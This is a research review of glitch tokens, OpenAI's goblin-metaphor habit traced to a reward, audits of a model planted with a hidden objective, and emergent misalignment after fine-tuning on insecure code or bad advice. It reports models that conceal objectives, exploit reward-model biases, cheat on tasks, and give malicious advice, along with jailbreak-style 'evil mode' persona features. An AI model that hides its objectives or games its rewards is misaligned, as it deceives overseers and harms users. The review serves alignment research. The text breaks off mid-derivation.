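In a model with separate input and output embeddings, a token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token occurs. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If it removed 0.01 per cent each time, an unused embedding would lose over 99 per cent of its length in 50,000 steps. A very short input embedding is therefore a sign that the token rarely appeared in training.

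Output embeddings need a different indicator, because training lowers the score of every token that is not the right next one. Tokens that are never right all move in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, call the result u, and calculate how far each token's direction is from it:

distance = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖)

Here ‖e‖ is the length of e. A distance of 0 means the two directions are the same, so the token is a strong suspect.

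Land and Bartolo could check both indicators on OLMo v1.7 because its training data is public. The indicators closely followed how often each token occurred in training, over ten orders of magnitude. They also tested the tokens with prompts that make a model repeat a string, and confirmed a token as under-trained if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent. Of 49,575 tokens in OLMo, 191 met this standard. Testing only the 2 per cent of tokens that looked most suspicious from the weights was enough to find 175 of them.

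Their results for other models also test the explanation, because some models share a tokeniser but were trained on different text. They prompted each model with the most suspicious 2 per cent of its tokens.

| Model | Tokeniser | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 999 | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 999 | 103 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 10 |
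| OLMo v1.7 | GPT-NeoX's | 993 | 178 |

GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser were trained on the same collection of text, and the model has very few bad tokens. OLMo uses the same tokeniser but was trained on different text, and it has many more. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed bad token in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. These results are what one would expect if bad tokens come from a mismatch between the tokeniser's training text and the model's, but the models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

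The developers of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, also published the text used to train the tokeniser, so Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens to their exact source. Several long tokens came from a single document that repeats a piece of dummy Latin to show how long a Java variable name can be, so one document can be enough to put a useless token in the vocabulary.

Newer models still have the problem. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 685 billion weights, to repeat "Azalera", and it wrote "saysay". To repair the fault, they added a small set of trainable weights to the later layers of several models, trained these weights on correct replies, and switched them on only for prompts containing a glitch token. This fixed 86.88 per cent of the glitch tokens on average. More training on the tokens therefore helps, as the explanation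 predicts. But the repair didn't change the embeddings, so it doesn't show that the embeddings caused the fault.

Fan and colleagues also use a much looser definition, counting any token that a model fails to repeat in one standard prompt as a glitch token. They found 4,743 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, about 15 per cent of the vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 in the base version.

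### Inferring training data from gpt-oss

Land and Bartolo used known training data to check what embeddings reveal. In 2025, another researcher tried to use the embeddings of gpt-oss to learn about its training text, which OpenAI had described only in general terms. OpenAI had just published the weights of gpt-oss, which shares its tokeniser with GPT-4o and GPT-5.

About 936 tokens in gpt-oss had very short embeddings. Nearly all were reserved tokens or bytes that don't occur in valid text, so training had probably never used them. Outside plain English text, many of the longest embeddings belonged to Chinese phrases from pornographic and gambling websites. The researcher could not explain why rare phrases should have longer embeddings than ordinary words.

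To test whether the models had learned these phrases, the researcher took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked several OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. The OpenAI models recognised some of the tokens, including one that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free", but failed on many others. A model receives a token as a single item, without its individual characters, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token appeared in training.

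The researcher concluded that OpenAI had trained these models on phrases from adult websites. The translations are much stronger evidence for this than the embeddings. All 50 tokens had long embeddings, yet the models failed to recognise many of them, so length was a poor guide to which tokens had been used in training. One reader objected that many things affect an embedding's length, and that removing tokens from the model's input would be a better test of their importance. The reader also pointed out that short embeddings indicate unused tokens only if the embeddings are untied and the developers applied weight decay in a particular way.

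Even a phrase that certainly occurred in training could have come from somewhere other than an adult website. The tokens that the models recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (rank correlation 0.448). Some of the GitHub pages were spam, but others were lists of phrases for moderators to block. OpenAI could have excluded every pornographic site and still trained its models on such a list. The correlation does not prove that it did, since a phrase with many results on GitHub may be common everywhere.

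### Tokens that a model cannot output

To repeat a token, a model must read it and then select it as output. A researcher who commented on the original discovery argued that these steps interfere with each other in models with tied embeddings, which use the same embedding for both. If a token never occurs in the training data, training keeps adjusting its output embedding to lower its score. In a tied model, this also changes the embedding used to read the token. In an untied model, the input embedding stays near its random starting point, apart from any weight decay. The researcher believed that GPT-3 was untied and warned against applying findings about GPT-2's embeddings to it.

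Rumbelow and Watkins compared three models by showing each a few examples of correct repetition, followed by one of 85 odd tokens.

| Model | Embeddings | Position of odd tokens | Odd tokens repeated | Ordinary words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tied | Near the centre | 21% | 82% |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | Far from the centre | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-J | Untied | Near the centre | 20% | 100% |

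GPT-J may have done badly because its embeddings are untied, as one reader suggested, but GPT-2 small has tied embeddings and did no better. Tying also can't fully explain where the odd tokens are, since the two versions of GPT-2 have them in opposite places. Rumbelow and Watkins suspect that tokens near the centre are harder to repeat. This fits all three models, but three are too few to settle it.

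A token's central position might matter for a geometrical reason. Suppose its output embedding e is exactly the average of three others. Its score, h · e, is then always the average of their scores. If those are 5, 1 and −3, it scores 1. Whatever h is, at least one of the other three scores as high or higher, so the token can never have the highest score alone. The same is true of any weighted average, and therefore of any token in the interior of the cloud of embeddings. A model cannot output such a token at temperature 0.

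*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) tests this idea on GPT-J by replacing h with 3 million random directions and recording which token wins for each. It found 510 tokens that never won, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 others from the list of 133. With random embeddings instead of GPT-J's, every token won at least 16 times. But most single letters, digits and punctuation marks also never won in GPT-J, even though language models output them constantly. A model's real activity is not random, so a token that never wins here may still win in use. The test also wrongly assumes that GPT-J uses the same embeddings for input and output.

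*A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens in GPT2* (2023) replaces the random sample with linear programming, which can determine whether any h would make a given token win. In the first calculation for GPT-2 XL, most of the suspect tokens could win, but none could after a correction for a constant that the model adds to each score. A note added later reports another error in the code and says that fewer tokens are probably impossible to output than the text suggests. The geometrical argument is sound, but these calculations don't establish how many tokens it applies to.

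### Why "distribute"?

A reviewer who later returned to the discovery considered the mechanism understood. In this account, the tokeniser had created tokens that hardly appeared in training, so the model mapped them to more or less random features and gave surreal replies. There is good evidence that the tokens were rare in training, and researchers can use this to predict which tokens will cause trouble, even in models they haven't tested before. But calling the features "random" doesn't explain the content of the replies.

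The replies did not change each time. When a reader asked text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3, for words associated with " SolidGoldMagikarp", it listed "Disperse", "Allocate", "Circulate" and other near-synonyms of "distribute". *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023) traces this association through several versions of GPT-3. The table gives the probability that each model assigned to the first piece of "disperse" and of "distribute" when it was asked to repeat the token.

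| Model | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| code-davinci-002 | 32% | 33% |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.99% | Almost 0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.1% | 99.8% |

OpenAI made the last two models by further training code-davinci-002, which already favoured both words. The fine-tuning strengthened one of the words in each model but did not create the association. The older davinci shows no sign of it. The post's guess is that embeddings start with random values, and that the one for " SolidGoldMagikarp" in code-davinci-002 happened to lie near the model's representation of distributing things. If so, a model with a different random start would give a different reply, much as the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues learned different rules from the same sentence pairs. Testing the guess would require training the model again from a new random start and asking it to repeat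 the same token.

Chance is unlikely to explain all the replies. Text-davinci-003 associated " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, with cryptocurrency, so it must have learned something about the name. GPT-5 answered a request to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" with the Malayalam word for "people". But text-davinci-003 linked " attRot", a variable from a game about space flight, to gods and mythology. All three tokens are rare, so nobody could tell from rarity alone which of them had kept some of its meaning.

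Rumbelow and Watkins estimate that about 15 per cent of the many thousands of replies they collected from the GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta contained " newcom", a piece of "newcomer" that the models can repeat without difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show this pattern, which remains unexplained even in outline. Rumbelow and Watkins wondered whether " newcom" had a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they could not check because OpenAI had not published them.

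## Goblin metaphors in ChatGPT and an objective planted in a test model

Glitch tokens cause trouble because a model has had too little training on them. OpenAI had the opposite problem with "goblin", which training had made so probable that ChatGPT used it in metaphors on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward.

### From complaints to a reward

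In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for both words to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52 per cent more common. These counts roughly dated the change but could not identify its cause, because a new model differs from its predecessor in its data, its rewards and much else.

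The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for this personality, an instruction that developers place before the conversation, told the model to be a nerdy, playful mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

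A general fashion on the internet would probably have spread more evenly. But the prompt itself asks for whimsy, so the model might have mentioned goblins more often there even if training had never encouraged them. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with its answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

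This comparison is the best evidence for the source of the habit, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. However, the figure counts datasets and doesn't show how much higher the answers with goblins scored. Those answers may also have been more playful in other ways. A better test would replace the goblin in an answer with a plainer word and score both versions, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

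### Why a search of the data could have misled

OpenAI also searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". It then identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Developers often fine-tune models on model-written answers. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins. The model then writes more answers like these, and developers use them as fine-tuning examples. The goblins in the data are therefore an effect of the reward, and they also help cause the habit in the next round of training. Someone who had started by searching the fine-tuning data might have concluded instead that the model mentioned goblins because people had written them into its examples.

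Suppose a reward raises the share of answers that mention goblins from 1 in 1,000 to 20 in 1,000. The developers save 100,000 of the answers for fine-tuning, and a search finds about 2,000 that mention goblins. They delete these, and the next model mentions goblins less often, so the data seems to have been the source. But if they keep the reward, the next round of reinforcement learning will make the mentions more frequent again. The search would have found the same number if people had written all 2,000 examples. To tell the two cases apart, the developers need to know who or what wrote the examples, or which answers the reward favours.

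The search therefore found training examples that could reinforce the habit, and the reward comparison found its likely source. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these examples a model wrote or how much they strengthened the habit, so the feedback loop is plausible but its importance is unknown.

### How the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet during training, mentions of the two creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. Any other influence that affected both groups of answers would also produce this pattern. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

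Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the spread directly in two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on answers that always mentioned a goblin and varied the system prompt used in training. When that prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. Llama 3.1 8B mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of its answers under the training prompt and 50.5 per cent under others, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. When the training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit appeared mostly under that prompt, and the gap was 61.9 points.

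Earlier training changed this. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three system prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the chosen prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Under the chosen prompt | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Without a system prompt, then under the chosen prompt | 72.8 | 68.0 |

After Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblin examples without a system prompt, further training under one prompt raised the goblin rate under the others from 46.4 to 68.0 per cent. Without the first stage, goblins hardly spread to the other prompts. If ChatGPT works similarly, the Nerdy reward alone might have left most of the goblins in Nerdy responses, and recycled answers in the general fine-tuning data could have helped them spread. The comparison with ChatGPT is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues trained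 their models on examples rather than with a reward, and every example contained a goblin.

They also replaced a fine-tuned model's activations, one layer at a time, with those it had before fine-tuning, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that introduce the reply. Where the habit had stayed narrow, doing this at the system prompt removed many of the goblins. In the model trained as a "helpful assistant", the tokens before the reply mattered more. The experiment shows which positions the habit depends on, but not how the activations there lead the model to mention goblins.

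### Why goblins?

In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one reader asked why the reward favoured goblins. The reader assumed that another language model had given the scores, in which case OpenAI's explanation leaves open why that model favoured them. Another reader guessed that the preference came from a stereotype of nerds as fantasy fans. Oks (2026) writes in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird* that human raters gave the scores. OpenAI doesn't say in its report who or what did.

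Oks also offers an explanation that doesn't require the scorer to value goblins at all. In reinforcement learning, an answer usually receives one score as a whole. In a simple version, the update for an answer is

Δθ = ηA · Σₜ ∇ log p(tokenₜ | earlier text)

where A, the advantage, says how much better or worse the answer scored than expected. Every token gets the same A, so a goblin in a well-liked joke becomes more probable along with the rest of the joke. A word unrelated to the score would be pushed up about as often as down. A word that often accompanies playful writing would rise overall, even if it did nothing for the score. The same word-swapping test would distinguish this explanation from a real preference for creatures.

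One forum reader suspected that ChatGPT's goblin metaphors came from a blog post that had called GPT-5 a "Research Goblin", but dropped the idea after learning that people had noticed goblins in April 2025, months before the post. OpenAI says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. The reward may therefore have amplified an existing tendency of unknown origin.

*Goblin mode 24 hours later* questions whether training with feedback caused the goblin metaphors, based on short questions put to several GPT models ten times each. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and none of its ten replies about fantasy and adventure mentioned a goblin. But OpenAI describes a habit of using creatures in metaphors, and a model with that habit need not name a goblin when asked for an animal. Ten trials would also have about a 90 per cent chance of missing a habit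 that appears in 1 per cent of responses.

*The goblins are the paperclips* raises a more serious objection to using the case as a model for other investigations. OpenAI could find the habit because it involved a single noun. A reward might change how often a model uses a tool or how it formats its answers, and a word search would not reveal that. OpenAI's reward comparison also relied on a word to sort the answers into two groups.

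### Do the fixes test the explanation?

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. This is weak evidence about the cause, because two thirds of the mentions had been in Nerdy responses. Removing the Nerdy prompt would have reduced the total even if the training reward had not encouraged them.

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the reward. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins and several other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the Codex prompt. It can suppress the words but leaves the model's weights unchanged.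 OpenAI also published a command for users who preferred to remove the instruction.

OpenAI made two other changes that do address the proposed causes: it removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But its report gives no figures for a model trained after both changes. Even a large drop in creature words in such a model would not show which change had worked, and other differences between the models might also explain it. A proper counterfactual test would require training copies of the same model with neither change, each change alone, and both.

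The evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the goblin metaphors is still strong, since the reward comparison fits both their concentration in Nerdy responses and the parallel rise during training. But the evidence is observational, and OpenAI reports nothing about the model's internals. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't let us predict which answer about, say, a software bug will contain a goblin.

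### An objective planted on purpose

OpenAI had no known correct answer to check its explanation against. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it.

Reward models score a language model's answers during training. The researchers planted an objective in a version of Claude by training it to seek high scores from reward models, even when the result was not what people wanted. They invented 52 biases for the reward models and taught Claude about them through made-up documents. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belongs there, and a preference for an unusual style of naming Python variables, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The researchers then trained Claude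 to conceal the objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, examining SAE features, and using prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

The result shows that people can uncover a planted objective, but it doesn't show how much each method contributed, because the successful teams had both the data and the weights. The test model's training data also included documents that described the biases in plain language, an advantage OpenAI lacked. A reward could teach ChatGPT to favour goblins without any document in its data describing that reward.

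Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on the documents and then on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the answer that exploited more of the biases. They left five biases out of the second stage, but the model came to exploit these more often as well. When they instead trained it to imitate only the high-scoring answers, it generalised less well to those five. Searching the documents would reveal the same 52 biases in both cases, but not how readily each model would exploit the five left out of the second stage.

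The replication also shows how much an audit's success can depend on the details of training. Marks and colleagues got their model to reveal information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of attempts by having it write the user's next message, and in 11.4 per cent by having it describe the assistant in the third person. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model once it had learned to conceal its objective.

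An SAE did reveal a possible clue, a feature that was active when the model gave needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, all of which exploit the invented biases. The feature was also active on the documents describing those biases. But before the extra training, it had responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the objective when they picked out the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

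SAEs helped little in a larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models with 14 planted behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent had up to ten guesses per attempt and found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using conversation alone. The best tool, in which another model generated many varied texts for the test model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. The tools generally worked better on models trained on documents describing a behaviour than on models trained on examples of it. Marks and colleagues' model had learned its biases from documents, while the goblins spread through examples and rewards. The agent had no tool for searching the training data, so the test is weak evidence about how well that method works.

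### Tracing a behaviour to the model's own answers

Training data attribution should in principle also find which of a model's own answers, or rollouts, taught it a behaviour during reinforcement learning. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this using a harness called BehaviorTrace on a model with 1.5 billion weights and a planted behaviour.

The test model was trained to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten examples introduced the association, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a bonus to some early rollouts that contained "QZXBT". In three earlier runs with a closely matched set-up, retraining without the rewarded rollouts reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. The attribution methods therefore had a real cause to find.

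At first they seemed to find it. The table shows what share of the rollouts selected by each method had received the bonus. The second row is a control that ranks training steps by gradient size and ignores the behaviour.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attribution method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

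The control did about as well because of how the training procedure, GRPO, calculates the advantage. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer with reward r gets

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If four answers receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8, their advantages are about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If all four receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The bonus creates differences within groups, so the steps where it was given tend to have larger gradients. A method can pick out those steps by gradient size without detecting anything about "QZXBT". Among the early steps in which the model learned something, every method did about as well as chance. This was partly unavoidable because Nautiyal recorded only one gradient per step and could not separate the rollouts within it.

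He then calculated separate gradients for newly generated answers and measured how often a method ranked an answer with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group. Guessing would score 0.5. The model's usual wording could inflate the scores, so he corrected for the probability the model assigned to each answer. After this correction, the attribution method scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in the three runs, and gradient size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. With a new set of answers from the second model, the attribution score fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. A researcher with only one run could have reported success or failure depending on which answers the model generated.

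Nautiyal found a more consistent signal in the trigger word. In all three runs, the gradient for the "QZXBT" tokens pointed in a similar direction to a target built from places where the model had actually used the word. In a whole answer, many unrelated tokens dilute this signal. Scoring individual words might therefore work better for a habit like the goblin metaphors, but it is less clear how this would help with flattery, which can be spread across an answer. The experiment used one small model, one planted word and one training procedure.

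These problems matter because researchers already want to use attribution to decide what a model learns from. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) proposes using influence scores to filter out rollouts with faulty reasoning during training. It uses a different procedure, PPO, and Nautiyal warns that the effect of gradient size may differ there. OpenAI avoided these problems in the goblin case by comparing the reward's scores for different answers. This identified a suspect reward, but not which answers the model had learned the habit from.

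## Insecure code that made models malicious

OpenAI found mentions of goblins when it searched its fine-tuning data for them, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a change in behaviour that the training examples did not show. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other chat models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) mentions praise for dictators and recommendations to commit crimes. Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

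Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become malicious, so training on code was not enough to cause the malice. The malice also largely disappeared when the answers contained the same flaws but the user had asked for insecure code for a security course, so the flaws were not enough either. The two insecure datasets differ mainly in what the answers imply about the assistant, which adds vulnerabilities without telling the user in the original dataset and provides them on request in the control.

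The contrast does not appear in every model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original effects were strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-weight Qwen model for programming. Nadaf trained a general Qwen model with 14 billion weights on the same two datasets. After training on the plain insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the educational version.

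### Why nobody expected it from the data

A person who read the 6,000 examples could have predicted that the model would write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out that people describe the training task as "producing insecure code" and the result as "being generally evil". Nothing in the first description suggests the second.

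But other descriptions also fit all 6,000 examples. The answers could equally come from a careless programmer or from someone who wants to harm the user, and these two would answer a question about dictators differently. The educational control helped to tell them apart because it kept the flaws in the code but removed the suggestion of malice.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect outside code. They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers in eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 answers at a time. Training on incorrect answers in any one area made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. A version of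 GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on undoing that training.

Reinforcement learning also produced this misalignment. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned in many of the areas they tried, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Its reasoning sometimes included references to playing another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

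### From 2.1 million features to ten

Wang and colleagues then looked for a better description of the change inside GPT-4o. They expected the relevant concepts to have formed in pretraining, so they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model's activity as it processed pretraining text. The activity came from the middle layer. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions that tend to draw out malicious answers, and calculated for each feature i:

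Δᵢ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They sorted the features by this difference and kept the 1,000 with the largest increases.

An increase can be a side effect, so the researchers next tested the features by steering. They added each of the 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and recorded how malicious its answers became. For the most effective features, they then set the strength as high as they could while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent. This left ten features, and subtracting them from the activity of the misaligned models made those models less malicious.

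The researchers interpreted the ten directions only after this, mainly from the passages that activated them most. The main result, that these directions control the behaviour, therefore holds even if some labels are wrong for the reasons described earlier.

The strongest feature was number 10, numbered that way because its increase was the tenth largest. None of the nine features with larger increases made the final list. Feature 10 was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. In chat data, it was active on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to break its rules, especially those that give it a character to play. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. When they added it to GPT-4o, the model's answers read like those of a comically evil character. Several of the other nine on the list were related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic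 bad advice.

The toxic persona feature explains some, but not all, of what the misaligned models do. Adding it led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while adding a feature for satire did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of adding a single feature.

### An early sign of misalignment

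The increase in feature 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly because the researchers chose it from a ranking of features by their average increase in nine of the same misaligned models.

Their experiment with mixed data is a better test. They kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 75 per cent of the code examples were insecure, or once 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

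So the feature can reveal an effect of training that the standard questions don't detect. A rise indicates that more data of the same kind would probably make a model give malicious answers. It doesn't mean that the model already gives them, since at 5 per cent the models gave none on the test.

The method began with questions known to produce malicious answers, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have such questions. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the 100 with the largest increases in activation. An auditor could read 100 labels, but would still need some idea of which behaviour to look for when steering.

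### Steering in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied the method to four models with public weights, with one change to the comparison. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good answers from the same field (medicine, law or computer security), instead of with the original model. Any feature whose activation rises simply because the training is about medicine should rise in both copies and cancel out.

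After fine-tuning on the bad answers, the models gave misaligned responses between 17 and 35 per cent of the time. The researchers took the 200 features with the largest increases in each field and picked about 30 per model whose labels suggested traits such as jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. They steered the well-behaved copies with one feature at a time. As a control, they steered three of the models with 50 features drawn at random from the same pool.

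| Model | Features chosen by label | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from one feature | Average rate, chosen | Average rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | Not given | Not given |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 4.6% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 2.2% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 3.3% | 0.2% |

All the rates are for settings that left at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The feature that reached 62 per cent was active on attempts to put a chatbot into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. It made Gemma 3 misaligned far more often than fine-tuning had.

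The random features came from the same group with large increases, but steering with them had almost no effect. Among the chosen features, too, the size of the increase did not predict the effect of steering. Comparing two models with an SAE therefore gives researchers a list of candidate features, but ranking them by size of increase does little to identify which ones matter. The labels were more helpful. SAE feature labels generally have a poor record, but here they considerably raised the chance of finding an effective feature, although four in five of the chosen features still failed.

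Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting one feature from the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 brought the rate close to 1 per cent in all three fields. Adding a feature that fine-tuning had weakened could have a similar effect. In Llama, adding a feature that is active when the assistant states its role cut the medical model's rate from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. But subtracting the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it, so a feature that can produce malicious answers may not be the one through which fine-tuning produced them.

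### Training on the documents that activate the features

If these features existed before fine-tuning, they must have come from pretraining. The four models' pretraining text is not public, so Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each activated a feature on average. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and ironic or cynical blog posts on many subjects.

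After finding texts that activate the features, the researchers fine-tuned models on those texts. For three features, they took documents from near the top of the ranking, had a language model invent a suitable user request for each, and removed leftover web formatting. They also had GPT-4o mini write new dialogues that were only inspired by these documents and, for comparison, dialogues inspired by random documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

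| Training pairs | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Model-written dialogues based on those documents | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| Model-written dialogues based on random documents | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Training on the human-written documents mostly damaged the models. It left 73 per cent of Gemma 2's answers and 32 per cent of Gemma 3's incoherent, compared with 16 and 10 per cent after training on dialogues based on the documents. Gentler training preserved coherence but produced hardly any misalignment. The dialogues also worked across models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.8 per cent misalignment after training on dialogues derived from the documents for Gemma 3's feature.

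Subject matter therefore contributes something, since dialogues based on the selected documents had a larger effect than those based on random ones, but it isn't enough on its own. In a separate test with 23 features, the researchers trained models on the raw documents for each feature, and in 21 cases the feature became more active. The models still didn't become coherently misaligned, so an increase in one of these features doesn't always lead to malicious answers. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pretraining to the role of the assistant, which is present in a dialogue but not in a web page about a villain.

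They could not tell whether the dialogues worked because of their format or because a model had written them. Human-written dialogues would help to separate the two. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had used something similar in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, taking questions and answers from a chemistry forum to avoid the hidden signals that model-written text can carry. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, which suggests that a model need not have written the text and is consistent with the idea that format matters. The most upvoted answers also caused misalignment, though less of it. Some of the effect may therefore come from further training wearing away what the model had learned about safe behaviour, whatever the quality of the answers.

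### Influence functions

Vetter and colleagues ranked documents by how strongly they activate a feature, which is a measure of similarity. An influence function instead estimates how training on an example affects the finished model. The score of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇φ(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here φ is the behaviour of interest expressed as a number, such as the loss on a test answer, and H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move. Without H⁻¹, the formula is essentially the product of two gradients used in TracIn. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If a change to the weights would raise the loss on many other examples, training on those examples will counteract it, so the score is smaller.

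The formula follows from asking what would happen if z counted slightly more. Adding ε · L(z, θ) to the training loss shifts its lowest point by some amount Δθ. At the new lowest point the gradient must again be zero, which requires approximately

H Δθ + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

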